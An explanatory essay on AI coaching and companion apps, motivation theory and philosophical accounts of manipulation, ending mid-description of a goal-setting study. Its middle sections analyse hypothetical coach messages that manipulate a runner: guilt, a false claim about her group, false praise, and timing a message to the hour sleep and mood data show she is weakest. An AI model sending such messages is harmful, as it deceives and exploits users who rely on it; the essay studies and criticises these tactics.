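# AI coaches and motivators, and where encouragement becomes manipulation

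## What AI coaches do and how motivation works

An AI coach is software that talks with a person over time to help them reach a goal or perform better. Earlier fitness and habit apps counted steps and sent fixed reminders. Current coaches run on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, so they can write a new message for each person and discuss the reply. People use them for exercise, sleep, careers and management, and similar products offer comfort or company.

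In an invented but ordinary example, a woman is training for a 10-kilometre race five weeks away, with three runs a week in her plan. One week she misses all three. On Monday morning her fitness app sends a message: "You've missed three sessions and the race is getting close. Did something get in the way?" She chooses "tired" from the options "no time", "tired" and "injured", and adds that work has been bad. The app replies that her watch recorded less than six hours' sleep on four of the past seven nights, suggests 20 easy minutes on Wednesday in place of the hard session she skipped, and offers a reminder at half past five. She accepts, runs for 18 minutes on Wednesday, and receives a short message of congratulation. The following week's plan has two runs instead of three.

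A decent human coach might have written much the same. But the app could have used its first message to warn her that she was about to lose a ten-week streak, tell her that all her friends had trained, or express disappointment in her. Any of these might also have got her out of the door on Wednesday, though that alone wouldn't make them acceptable. Judging whether they are requires some idea of what the software does at each step and why people act.

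### Products in use in late 2026

Google has described its fitness coach in more detail than most companies. On 19 May 2026 the Fitbit app became Google Health, and the Google Health Coach, which runs on the company's Gemini models, left its public preview. The coach is included in a subscription that costs $9.99 a month or $99 a year. New subscribers start with a conversation about their goals, daily routine, equipment and injuries. The coach then uses their exercise and sleep data and anything else they share, which can include food logs, menstrual cycle, location and, in the United States, medical records. According to Google's help page, it is open to adults with a Fitbit or Pixel Watch in 37 countries. The redesign also removed the app's badges, and the coach now congratulates people in words. Blake (2026), in *‘The coach suggested I ditch my dog’*, reported some users' complaints about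 its advice, and TechRadar's *The latest Google Health update lets you hide the AI Coach* describes an update that lets users hide it.

Career and executive coaches mostly reach people through their employers. One of the better known is Nadia, from the company Valence, which had more than 50 deployments in Fortune 500 firms by September 2025, according to HRTech Edge's *Valence Raises $50M Series B to Scale Nadia*. That figure comes from the vendor and counts contracts, not how many employees talk to Nadia or how often. Valence says Nadia sends check-in messages, follow-up reminders and calendar invitations between sessions. Maia, which the Auckland company LearningPlanet launched in August 2026, does less. It answers an employee's question with a one-sentence key idea, a suggested next step and a list of videos, according to Tarre's *LearningPlanet launches Maia AI coach for workplace learning*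 (2026). Other firms combine software with people. EZRA's Loop, described in *EZRA Launches Loop to Give Every Manager a Coach* (2026), gives each manager an accredited human coach and Cai, an AI partner that keeps track of earlier conversations, priorities and the organisation's circumstances.

Therapy-style apps, whether or not any regulator has approved them as treatment, use techniques from psychotherapy in conversation. Such an app might ask someone to write down the thought "I always fail", list the evidence for and against it, and rate how convincing it still seems. Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner and have no goal beyond the relationship. They are not strictly coaches, but they use many of the same techniques. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) names Replika, Character.AI, Candy.AI and Nomi.AI. Sara Megan Kay, who found Replika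 in 2021 and calls her companion Jack her husband, told Axios that most people who choose AI for companionship know what they are getting into: "We're lonely, not stupid." *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) cites a count in which the number of active companion apps rose from 16 in 2022 to 337 in July 2025.

Estimates of how many people use chatbots in these ways depend a good deal on who runs the survey and how. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. A fifth said they use chatbots for diet and fitness information, 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. Younger adults use them more for these purposes. Among those under 30, 30% use chatbots for diet and fitness information, and 1 in 5 get emotional support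 from them (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*). *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites surveys with higher numbers, including one in which 24% of US adults reported using chatbots for mental health and another in which 16% had used AI for social companionship.

*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) found that 20.2% of 2,002 adults in Britain had used an AI companion at least once, about five times Pew's figure for companionship. Part of the gap arises because the question counted anyone who had ever used a companion, and nearly a third of those users had tried one only once or twice. The sample probably also contributed, because respondents were recruited through Prolific, an online panel, and 92.7% of them had used a language model, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC.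 The 20% figure is therefore likely to be too high for the country as a whole. About 9% of the sample used a companion at least weekly.

The product categories describe what companies sell better than what people do, because the same chatbot can write someone's marathon plan and console them when they're upset. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) analysed 467 American and British adults who use AI socially, and 74.9% named a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini as their companion. Only 19.7% named a dedicated app.

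### The coaching loop

Every AI coach repeats the same five steps: someone chooses a goal, and the app measures behaviour, writes a message, records the response, and adjusts the next message. A human coach does this too, but perhaps once a week and partly from memory. An AI coach can do it several times a day for a very large number of people and keep every reply.

The coaching cycle starts with a goal. Users of Google's coach state their goals in the first conversation, then agree with the coach on weekly targets, which they can change at any time. A weekly cardio target has replaced the old daily goal, so someone who is ill on Tuesday can make up the exercise on Saturday. This affects how the rest of the cycle feels, because missing Tuesday's exercise no longer counts as a failure.

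AI coaches can measure behaviour most easily when a sensor records it. About four in ten US adults own a smartwatch, according to Gottfried and colleagues, and a watch can log a run automatically. A workplace coach has no such sensor, so when a manager is practising difficult conversations, it relies mostly on the manager's own account of how the last one went. A companion app can measure little beyond the conversation itself and how often and for how long the person opens the app.

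An app built on a language model typically gives the model a block of text that the user never sees, and the model writes its message from that. The text contains the developer's instructions on tone and limits, the person's goal, recent readings and notes from earlier conversations. Google's coach bases its daily suggestions on the user's readiness, progress towards the weekly target and the weather. Timing is also part of this step, since the same sentence can have quite different effects at half past five and at midnight.

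The app can then store the person's response, such as a completed run, a typed answer or a tap on a button, or record that the message was left unopened. Google offers "quick-reply chips", ready-made answers that save typing. Software can also compare fixed answers like these more easily than free text.

An AI coach adjusts to users' responses in two ways. For the individual user, the app adds each new response to its stored notes and draws on them for the next message, but the underlying model stays the same. Across all users, the developer can pool the responses, see which kinds of message did best, and rewrite the instructions or retrain the model to produce more of them. The developer has to choose a measure of "best", which could be steps walked, user ratings or time in the app. Engineers call this measure the reward when a system is trained or tuned to increase it.

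Bhatia (2026), in *I've used Google Health for 2 months. Here's what I love*, describes the loop going slightly wrong. Bhatia liked the short summaries and notifications that arrived through the day, but once asked the coach whether it was fine to take two supplements, magnesium and glutathione, together before bed. The app stored this passing question as a habit, and the coach then asked almost every evening whether Bhatia was sticking to the routine. Bhatia began taking health questions to the ordinary Gemini chatbot instead. Bhatia also found no screen that lists what the coach has retained and no way to make it forget something, while Google says on its help page that users can check or delete data they have shared with the coach at any time. Both could be true if Google means records such as sleep and workouts and Bhatia means the notes the software makes from conversation. Users would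 need to see those notes to understand why a message arrived.

### Whose interests the coach serves

The user and the developer both have an interest in every coaching message, and often so does a third party who pays. They usually want the same thing. For example, a runner wants to finish her race, and a company that helps her has a good chance of keeping her as a customer.

The interests of developers and users diverge in fairly predictable places. A developer that relies on subscriptions needs people to renew, so it loses revenue when a user succeeds in forming a habit and no longer needs a coach. Google also sells the watches that its coach depends on. It has ruled out one obvious conflict by committing not to use Fitbit users' health and wellness data for Google Ads, but like any subscription business, it still has an interest in renewals.

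An employer that pays for a coach wants better work, and perhaps also information. *How Valence’s agentic AI makes workplaces more human* (2026), by Insight Partners, an investor in Valence, lists "real-time organizational insights" among the things that even 10,000 human coaches could not match. As Tarre noted, managers whose staff use Maia can turn its prompts into assignments, which makes a suggestion the employee was free to ignore part of the job. An insurer that paid for a fitness coach would want fewer claims. A football club would want its striker fit for Saturday, which is usually good for the striker too, but not if an injured knee needs two more weeks to heal.

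Whoever pays for the app can be involved at any step of the loop, by choosing the goal, deciding what the app measures, or reading the record. In the opening exchange, the runner typed that work had been bad. She paid for the app herself, so saying this did her no harm. If her employer had paid for it, she would have had reason to wonder who else might see her answer, and she might well have just tapped "no time".

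### Self-determination theory

To describe how a message affects someone's motivation, we need to distinguish between kinds of motive. Sport psychologists most often use self-determination theory, developed by Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. They were more concerned with the kind of motivation a person has than with the amount, which is the focus of many other theories. Mossman, Slemp and colleagues (2022) set out the theory's main parts in *Autonomy support in sport and exercise settings*.

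They start from three psychological needs, which they take to be universal. Autonomy is the need to endorse one's actions and feel that they are one's own. A runner who follows a coach's plan exactly still acts autonomously if she agrees with it. Competence is the need to succeed at challenging tasks and to get better at them. Relatedness is the need to belong and to feel cared about by people who matter. Critics of the claim that these needs are universal have asked whether autonomy matters as much in societies that put the group first, though Mossman and colleagues found no such difference between cultures in the sport studies they pooled.

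The theory then places reasons for acting along a scale, from outside pressure to enjoyment of the activity itself. Here is the runner's Wednesday session at each point.

| Type of motivation | Why she runs on Wednesday | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Amotivation (no motive) | She has no reason to go, and probably stays at home | Neither |
| External regulation | Her employer's wellness scheme pays for each run she logs | Controlled |
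| Introjected regulation | She would feel ashamed of missing a fourth session | Controlled |
| Identified regulation | She values her health and thinks running protects it | Autonomous |
| Integrated regulation | Looking after her body fits the rest of how she wants to live | Autonomous |
| Intrinsic motivation | She enjoys running by the river in the evening | Autonomous |

Controlled motivation means acting to avoid guilt or punishment or to gain reward or approval, while autonomous motivation means acting because one values or enjoys the activity. Controlled motivation can come from within, which is easy to miss in the third row. Nobody is threatening the runner who would feel ashamed, and she might sincerely say that she is pushing herself. The theory still classes her motive as controlled because she is acting under pressure, even though the pressure is now her own. A message that plays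 on guilt can therefore produce controlled motivation without a threat or prize.

People also move along the scale. Deci and Ryan call this internalisation, in which a person adopts a reason that began as someone else's. Someone may start running because a doctor insisted, keep going for a while out of guilt, and a year later regard it as part of her life. Her reasons in the first week are therefore a poor guide to her later ones, and a coach can help or hinder the change.

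Sport psychologists describe two broad coaching styles in these terms. A coach who supports autonomy offers choices, gives reasons for tasks, acknowledges athletes' feelings, and gives feedback on skill without pressure. The coach also tries to keep athletes from judging their worth by each result, and avoids overt controls such as prizes and punishments. A controlling coach uses pressure, guilt, threats or withdrawn approval to make athletes comply. A supportive coach can still set limits and make demands, for example by setting a hard session and explaining its purpose.

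The Monday message in the opening exchange mostly fits the first description. The coach asked what had got in the way, and in its next reply it gave a reason for the easier run and left the decision to her. Real products are often mixed. Google's app has dropped its badges and lets people move exercise around within the week, both arguably in line with the theory, but it also keeps a weekly leaderboard where friends compete on steps and cardio load. The leaderboard may give some runners a sense of company and make others feel inferior every week.

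The measurements that drive the loop don't capture any of these differences. A watch records the same 18 minutes whether the runner went out for money, from shame or for pleasure, and a developer who tunes messages to increase completed runs will count all three as equal successes. The coach in the exchange asked the runner only why she hadn't gone, though a coach that can hold a conversation could also ask why she went when she did.

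## What makes influence manipulative

A coach who wants a tired runner to go out on Wednesday can give her facts, but can also make a joke, pick a good moment, sound confident, or bring up how she felt at the end of her last race. Most of this isn't rational persuasion, which works by giving a person relevant facts and reasons to weigh. It isn't coercion either, because she can still stay at home. If everything between the two counted as manipulation, and manipulation were always wrong, a coach would do wrong just by speaking warmly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a survey that the philosopher Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, calls this a radical conclusion that few people would accept. *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* (2024) gives the counterexample of dressing up for a job interview, which neither persuades the interviewers by argument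 nor coerces them, and doesn't seem to manipulate them either.

Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses or degrades a person's judgement, but philosophers dispute what exactly that requires. Noggle and Shlomo Cohen both published books on the question in 2025, and De Marco and Davies, in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, announced a September 2026 issue in which the two respond to each other. The dispute matters in practice because, as Klenk (2024) points out in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, a developer trying to prevent hidden influence will build a different product from one trying to prevent social pressure.

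### Six messages to one runner

Suppose the runner in the opening example has missed her three sessions. In her first conversation with the app, she wrote that she wanted to feel fit again after a year at a desk. The app could send any of these messages.

- The race fact: "The race is five weeks away, and your plan has 15 runs left." This is true.
- Her own reason: "When you started, you wrote that you wanted to feel fit again."
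- The guilt message: "I'm disappointed in you."
- The false group claim: "Everyone in your running group went out today." In fact, four of the nine did.
- The false praise: "Your pace on your last run was excellent." It was slower than her average, and the app has the figures.
- The timed fact: the same true sentence about the race, held back until ten at night, when her sleep and mood data show that she is exhausted and low.

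The race fact and the timed fact have the same wording, so if we judge them differently, it must be because of when the timed fact was given and why it was given then.

### Five accounts of manipulation

The simplest account is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this fits the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a flashed slogan makes someone buy a drink without thinking. It doesn't fit any of the six messages, because the runner reads each one and decides what to do, as do most people who are nagged or guilt-tripped. But if "bypassing" covers every influence that isn't rational, the account is far too broad. A frightening photograph in an anti-smoking campaign, an appeal to imagine how someone else feels, and nearly every half-time talk would count as manipulation. Philosophers can avoid this by treating emotion as part of good reasoning, but they must then say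 which emotional appeals are fair, which is close to the original question.

Jason Hanna, Moti Gorin and Massimo Renzo have developed a better version, in which manipulation makes a person's reasoning worse or stops it from following her reasons. On Renzo's view, the manipulator uses someone's ability to act on reasons against her, so that she fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines an AI output as manipulative if it is likely to influence people by exploiting their biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in a way likely to degrade how they decide. Such definitions still leave open which reasons matter. An exhausted runner has reasons to train and to rest, and somebody has to judge which she is neglecting.

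Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, treats manipulation as a kind of trickery that can involve more than false beliefs. He describes three "levers": belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting. People should believe what is true and attend to what is relevant, most want to do what they think they have most reason to do, and have emotions that suit the situation and draw their attention to what matters in it. A manipulator tries to move one of these levers away from its ideal. In one of Noggle's examples, Jill is worried about layoffs at her firm. While she and her partner Jack are arguing about whose family to visit for the holidays, Jack reminds her of the layoffs. He isn't lying, but he is focusing her attention on something irrelevant to the argument so that her anxiety will make her easier to bully.

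Noggle judges the ideal by what the influencer believes, just as a liar is someone who says what they believe is false. This allows many emotional appeals. If I describe starving children vividly because I think you care too little about them, I am trying to move you towards what I think is the right response, which Noggle calls counselling. A therapist who conditions a patient to want what the patient already believes is worth doing isn't manipulative either. But the view also implies that a coach who sincerely thinks missing three runs is shameful doesn't manipulate a runner by shaming her. Noggle accepts this, and adds that we can still criticise such a person for being cruel or pushy.

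*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits vulnerabilities in how people decide. Nearly everyone has some of these vulnerabilities, such as the urge to follow the crowd, while others are personal, such as a particular fear or a shortage of money. The influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware. Lying is one way to hide influence, but a cafeteria that puts healthier food at eye level is also plausibly manipulative on this account because it relies on diners not noticing. A nutrition label isn't. An open guilt trip is, strictly speaking, only a failed attempt at manipulation, since a person who recognises it can take it into account like any other influence.

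In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk objects to defining manipulation as hidden, because it is sometimes overt. House buyers may know why the estate agent has filled the kitchen with the smell of fresh cookies, and customers can see that a company has made its subscription exhausting to cancel. Klenk also objects on moral grounds that if manipulation is hidden by definition, exposing it ends it, which invites us to ask victims to be more alert when we should be regulating the people who manipulate them.

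On Klenk's alternative account, influence is manipulative if it aims at a result and the choice of method isn't explained by a wish to show the other person reasons. Klenk first called this fault "carelessness", but *Rethinking Manipulation* renames it "indifference" because a manipulator may plan with great care. One of Klenk's examples is a health assistant that looks at a user's recent purchases and writes, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." We could test such a message by comparing it with what the assistant would have written if its aim had been to reveal reasons. Klenk admits that the idea of revealing reasons needs a fuller definition, and that all generative AI might count as manipulative on this account, which would make the account useless for telling good products from bad ones. The account may also be too broad when applied to people, since a coach doesn't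 say "good morning" to reveal reasons, and it would be odd to call that manipulation.

Other philosophers focus on pressure that stops short of coercion. In their 1986 history of informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that a patient will upset them by refusing a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but takes the drug to stay on good terms. The patient could have refused, though it would have been awkward. Few of these philosophers think all manipulation works this way, so pressure is better understood as one sufficient condition for it. Joel Rudinow had already defined manipulation in 1978 as either deceiving someone or playing on a supposed weakness.

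Either-or definitions like these cover more cases, but they don't explain what a lie and a week of nagging have in common. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, Noggle argues that both get someone to make a mistake. He argues that pressure works only if people act against their own better judgement. This fits a runner who goes out on a sore knee to stop her app's constant reminders, even though she believes she ought to rest. It fits less well if she sensibly decides that 20 minutes of easy running is worth it to stop the reminders for the evening.

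### Where the accounts disagree

None of these philosophers has judged the six messages, but their definitions imply the verdicts below. The first column of verdicts uses the version of the definition in which manipulation worsens reasoning, because all six messages would pass under the literal version.

| Message | Worsens reasoning | Trickery | Hidden influence | Indifference | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
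| Race fact | No | No | No | Depends why the app chose it | No |
| Her own reason | No | No | No | Depends why the app chose it | No |
| "I'm disappointed in you" | Yes, if guilt crowds out better reasons | Yes from an app, no from a sincere human coach | No, if she sees through it | Probably | Yes |
| False group claim | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| False praise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
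| Timed fact | Probably | Depends what the developer believes | Yes | Yes, if the app chose the hour only because it works | No |

Only the false group claim is manipulative on all five accounts. It is a lie, and it pressures her by suggesting that only she stayed at home. The false praise is not manipulative on the pressure account because she loses nothing by ignoring it. The link between lying and manipulation is less settled than the table suggests. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, warns that people may argue past each other because they don't agree on what "deception" and "manipulation" mean.

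Whether the guilt message is manipulative can depend on who is speaking. If a human coach is really disappointed and thinks the runner deserves to feel a little guilty, the message is not trickery in Noggle's sense. But a developer who has an app say it is disappointed, without believing that software can be, is trying to give the runner a false belief about the app's feelings.

The hidden-influence and pressure accounts lead to opposite conclusions about whether the guilt message or the timed fact is worse. If what matters most is that people can see what is influencing them, a plain expression of disappointment is less worrying than a true sentence sent at a carefully chosen hour. It is more worrying if what matters most is that they can refuse without unpleasant consequences. I don't see why a developer should have to pick one of these concerns, since a person can be wronged in either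 way. But the timed fact deserves more attention when it comes from an AI coach, because a human coach rarely has a record of someone's sleep and mood. Susser and colleagues discuss a close parallel, in which a psychiatrist's advertisements appear to people who seem depressed, at the hours when they are thought to feel worst. Susser and colleagues would condemn this tactic even if the advertisements were accurate in every detail.

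A developer can be held responsible for choosing the runner's worst hour to send a message, even though the app has to send it at some hour and any hour will have some effect. Defenders of nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, have argued that this kind of influence is unavoidable, since a cafeteria has to put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man on a crowded underground train. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door as it closes.

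Only the indifference account allows even the race fact to be manipulative. Suppose one app sends it because the runner needs to know how much training is left, and another sends it because it produced the most completed runs in a trial. She would read the same sentence either way. If Klenk is right, an auditor couldn't reliably detect manipulation from transcripts alone, and would also need to know how the app chose its messages. I think this is correct about auditing, though it seems harsh to condemn a message that an honest coach would have sent anyway. The verdict is milder if we follow Klenk in comparing the message with what the app would have written to reveal reasons, because the two might well be identical.

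Software makes it harder to settle whether manipulation requires intention. Noggle's 1996 account requires someone who means to lead the runner astray, but a system that tests hundreds of messages and keeps the most successful may produce a guilt trip that nobody planned. The encyclopedia sets out several possible responses. We could say that manipulation never needed intention, that there is no manipulation without it, or that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. We could also blame a designer who took too little care to prevent manipulation. Marcia Baron has argued that even a human manipulator needs only the aim of getting their way and recklessness about how they do it. For an AI coach, the designer's lack of care seems the most useful thing to examine, because a developer can inspect the messages that a system has learned to favour.

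### The disclosure test

Not everyone thinks we need a definition of manipulation. Cohen treats it as a cluster of features, such as exploiting a person's weaknesses or not being open, with no sharp boundary. Anne Barnhill argues that in much practical work, agreeing on a definition matters less than finding the feature people object to and asking whether it is a problem.

The disclosure test is one way of doing this. It asks whether a person would still accept an influence, and whether it would still work, if someone told her about it. The race fact passes easily. The app could add "I mention this because it may affect which runs you keep", and nothing would change. The reminder of her own reason should survive too. The false group claim and the false praise both fall apart, because the app would have to admit that they weren't true. (Whether praise keeps some of its effect even then is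 a question for experiments.)

The test is most helpful with the timed fact, where several verdicts depend on motive. An honest note might read, "We waited until now because you're exhausted, and exhausted people agree to more." Many runners would switch the feature off. Many would keep it if the honest note were instead, "You asked me to check in on bad days." The app uses the same data and sends the message at the same hour in both cases, but the runner has good reason to treat them differently.

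One weakness is that the two halves of the test can give different results. The runner may reject the guilt message and feel guilty anyway. Susser and colleagues say that telling people they are being manipulated isn't enough to neutralise the manipulation, and that people would also need to understand who is doing it, how and why. So an influence isn't necessarily fair just because it still works after disclosure, as the smell of cookies does on buyers who know about it.

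Acceptance isn't fully reliable either. Someone who is lonely or worn out may agree to treatment she would otherwise refuse. Klenk imagines an AI system that gradually changes its users' views about what counts as manipulation, until they regard being tricked as legitimate persuasion. Their approval would then result partly from the influence it was supposed to justify.

The test can also reject harmless influence. A coach might chat about a film to stop a nervous runner from dwelling on the start of a race. Announcing the purpose would spoil the effect, but hardly anyone would object to the chat. Cohen does count it as manipulation to calm someone's insecurities by non-rational means, though he thinks there is often nothing wrong with doing so.

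In practice, the developer usually guesses the user's answer, and has an interest in guessing yes. A company could instead tell a sample of users exactly how it times and chooses its messages, then count how many turn the feature off. The result would still depend on how clearly the company explained its methods, but it would be better evidence than the developer's guess.

### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

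El-Sayed and colleagues separate two kinds of harm. Outcome harm comes from what a person does or believes as a result of the influence. Process harm comes from the manipulation itself, which damages the person's autonomy or the integrity of her thinking regardless of the outcome. In their scheme, rational persuasion does no process harm as long as it suits its audience, so overwhelming someone with technical terms she can't follow wouldn't be exempt.

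Either kind of harm can occur without the other. The race fact could persuade a runner to train on an injured foot, a bad outcome from a fair process. The false group claim could get her out for a pleasant 20 minutes, but she would still have been deceived. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of an AI system that persuades people to count calories, which might help one person reach a healthy weight but harm another who is already underweight. They also note that real coaches mix their methods. A fitness coach might give a client sound evidence about exercise and shame them about their body in the same conversation.

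They recommend that developers pay more attention to process, partly because outcomes vary from person to person and have many causes. This seems reasonable for coaching, where a company can examine a false claim about a group before release but can't know how it will affect every runner who believes it. Their claim that there is widespread consensus against the process harms of manipulation is too strong. Cohen argues that manipulation isn't typically bad. Sophie Gibert argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong only because it infringes some other right, not because of what it does to a person's deliberation.

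Philosophers also disagree about whether the harm is to autonomy. Susser and colleagues think it is, because manipulation can lead people to pursue ends they haven't chosen or to act for reasons that aren't really their own. Sarah Buss argues that a manipulator usually relies on the victim making her own choice, so the choice remains hers. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a direct response to Susser and colleagues, goes further, contending that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and that researchers would need to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. One answer to Buss is that a person who chooses on false information is less able to reach her own goals, even if nobody has taken the choice away. The runner who believes her pace was excellent may then set a target she can't meet.

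The autonomy in this dispute overlaps with the need for autonomy in self-determination theory, but influence can undermine one without undermining the other. An employer who openly pays the runner for each run gives her a controlled motive without manipulating her. False praise might make her feel competent and help her enjoy running, but it would still be a lie. High motivation in a user survey therefore doesn't show that the coach has treated users fairly, and a fair message may do little to motivate them.

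### Manipulating people for their own good

AI coaches have an excuse for manipulation that advertisers usually lack, because the user has asked for help with a goal of her own. But few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it hurts someone, which would make a lie acceptable if it led to a healthy run. Susser and colleagues consider a well-meaning manipulator who subtly gets a man to eat better, exercise and work hard. The man is healthier and perhaps richer, but he no longer understands why he acts this way. They compare him to someone who loses a lifelong bad habit overnight and is glad, but also confused and suspicious about the cause.

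In a harder case from the encyclopedia, a woman has freely decided to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Here the manipulation seems to support her autonomy. Many people would say that the friend acted rightly on balance but should have used an honest method if one was available. On this view, manipulation is what philosophers call *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is always a moral reason against it, but something more important can outweigh that reason. Baron, by contrast, allows that some manipulation isn't wrong at all. Tricking an opponent in a game would be an example.

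Renzo thinks manipulation is still a problem when the manipulator shares the person's goal, because it takes away the person's freedom to decide whether and how to pursue it. The runner, for example, entered the race before work went badly, and she may now prefer to sleep. A coach that deceives her into training serves the goal she set in her first conversation but overrides whatever she would decide today.

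Buss makes the best case for tolerating some manipulation. She argues that manipulation and deception are common in human life and often harmless or even valuable. Her main example is courtship, which may require some of both. A coach's slightly exaggerated confidence before a race may belong in the same category. But the argument is weaker for an app that contacts someone several times a day, partly because Susser and colleagues' main worry is that online manipulation will become a routine part of life. They accept that a benefit can outweigh the harm, as when manipulation is the only way to save a life, but they expect such cases to be rare. An ordinary missed run isn't such a case, because the app could send the race fact or remind her of her own reason, and if neither worked, it could ask whether she still wanted to do the race.

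Consent complicates this, because some people would knowingly choose a health assistant that uses manipulative tactics if they expected it to work. Klenk leaves open whether that choice is reasonable. Athletes make a similar choice when they agree to harsh treatment from a human coach. A tactic that the user understood and asked for would not be manipulation on the hidden-influence account. It still would be on the pressure account, though perhaps a permissible kind. Consent to one tactic also may not cover others. A runner who ticks "be tough on me" in January has accepted blunt messages about missed sessions, but she hasn't obviously agreed to lies about her running group, or to an app that in March looks for the nights when she is least able to say no. Legislators have their own definitions of manipulation, and a tactic may still meet them even if the user consented.

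Concern about manipulation can itself become disrespectful. Sarah Skwire made this criticism of the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, arguing that they were too quick to assume that poorer consumers had been manipulated when they made choices the economists thought foolish. Someone reviewing the runner's record could make the same mistake. If she drops out of the race after an honest exchange with her coach, the record will show a missed goal, but she may have decided she would rather have her evenings back.

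## Setting goals and feeling answerable to a machine

The runner told her app that she wanted to feel fit again, which gave her a reason to run but didn't tell her when or how far. By the end of the first conversation she had a race, a date and three runs a week, and the app had promised to ask how they went. The plan and the promise both shape what follows, because every later message refers back to the plan and she judges her success by it. The promise is the stranger of the two, since software can't be disappointed if she skips a run. Researchers have tested both goal-setting and check-ins in randomised trials.

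### From a vague wish to a specific goal

Goal-setting theory, which the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham developed, holds that people achieve more with specific, difficult but attainable goals than with vague ones. Such goals direct attention, increase effort and encourage persistence, provided people are committed to them. Peter Gollwitzer added the "implementation intention", an if-then plan that ties an action to a cue. For example, "I'll run more" becomes "If it's Wednesday and I've shut my laptop, I'll put on my running shoes." The cue should then prompt the action without a new decision each week.

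A chatbot can apply both ideas with little more than a checklist, as Schimpf, Maier and colleagues (2026) show in *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*. They divided the conversation into stages, such as making the goal specific, adjusting its difficulty, and choosing an action and a cue. Hidden instructions listed for the model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, what a complete answer needed at each stage. A specific goal needed a clear time and a measurable outcome. If either was missing, the model asked one question about it and moved on only when the answer was complete. When someone offered "this evening" as a cue, the model asked for something more concrete.

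In December 2024, 543 adults in the UK each set a personal goal with one of five versions of this bot. The simplest worked like a form. It explained what good goals and plans look like and left people to write their own. The second guided them step by step with fixed messages. The other three added suggestions (three examples tailored to the person), feedback (questions about missing details), or both. Independent coders then scored the goals and plans from 0 to 4.

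| Version | Goal specificity | Plan quality | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | 2.15 | 0.85 | 5.87 |
| Guidance | 2.74 | 2.11 | 5.56 |
| Guidance and suggestions | 2.63 | 1.79 | 5.52 |
| Guidance and feedback | 3.41 | 3.29 | 5.36 |
| All three | 3.62 | 3.24 | 5.22 |

Guidance alone, which needs no language model, improved both goals and plans. Both improved a good deal further when the bot also gave feedback by questioning what people had written. Suggestions, which were examples of what people might write, added no measurable benefit over guidance alone.

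The last column, however, shows that people who used the full chatbot were less inclined to act on their plans than people who had filled in the form. Schimpf, Maier and colleagues suggest that working out the details may have made it clearer how much the goal would demand, or that the bot may have left people feeling less in charge. Seeing the demands clearly is not necessarily bad, because someone who learns on the first day that a race means three runs a week can save herself trouble by deciding against it. Leaving people feeling less in charge would be a fault in the coach. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also ended with the conversation, so it can't show whether better plans led to more action.

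Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) did follow people up in *Optimized but Unowned*, which tested a more extreme kind of help, where the AI writes the whole goal. They asked 470 American adults to write a reflection on the past year. Half then wrote three goals of their own. The other half had to retype, word for word, three goals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had drafted from their reflection. The AI's goals were better formed, scoring 4.69 out of 5 on a standard checklist (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound), compared with 3.70 for the goals people wrote themselves. But people who copied the AI's goals felt less that the goals were their own, averaging 4.19 out of 7, compared with 6.22 for people who wrote theirs. Two weeks later, 332 people returned. Of those who had written their own goals, 72.8% said they had acted on at least two, compared with 46.6% of those who had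 copied the AI's.

The loss of ownership was about 55% larger among people with little confidence in their general abilities than among the most confident. Chi and colleagues expect these same people to be the likeliest to ask an AI for help. However, nobody in the AI group could change a word or turn a goal down. A coach that offers a draft and invites the user to rewrite it might do much less damage. The two experiments at least suggest that a coach should ask the runner for the missing date and let her choose the race. (Asking why the race matters to her, as counsellors do in motivational interviewing, is a separate technique.)

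### Why a promised check-in changes behaviour

Suppose the coach ends the conversation by saying it will ask on Sunday how the week went. If the runner skips Wednesday's run, she will now have to report it. Knowing this on Wednesday, she may start preparing an excuse, find that it isn't very good, and go for the run. Psychologists call the sense that one will have to answer to someone for one's progress "felt accountability". It depends mainly on expecting that someone will evaluate what one did.

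People may feel answerable to a machine as well as to a person. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people apply social habits to computers that communicate in ordinary language, often without thinking about it. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) tested whether this extends to coaching. The study randomly assigned 517 employed adults, nearly all in the UK and US, to one of three ways of setting three career goals for the coming month. One group talked to Leon, an AI career coach running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, for about 22 minutes on average. Another answered written questions on much the same topics for at least 20 minutes. The third only typed in their goals.

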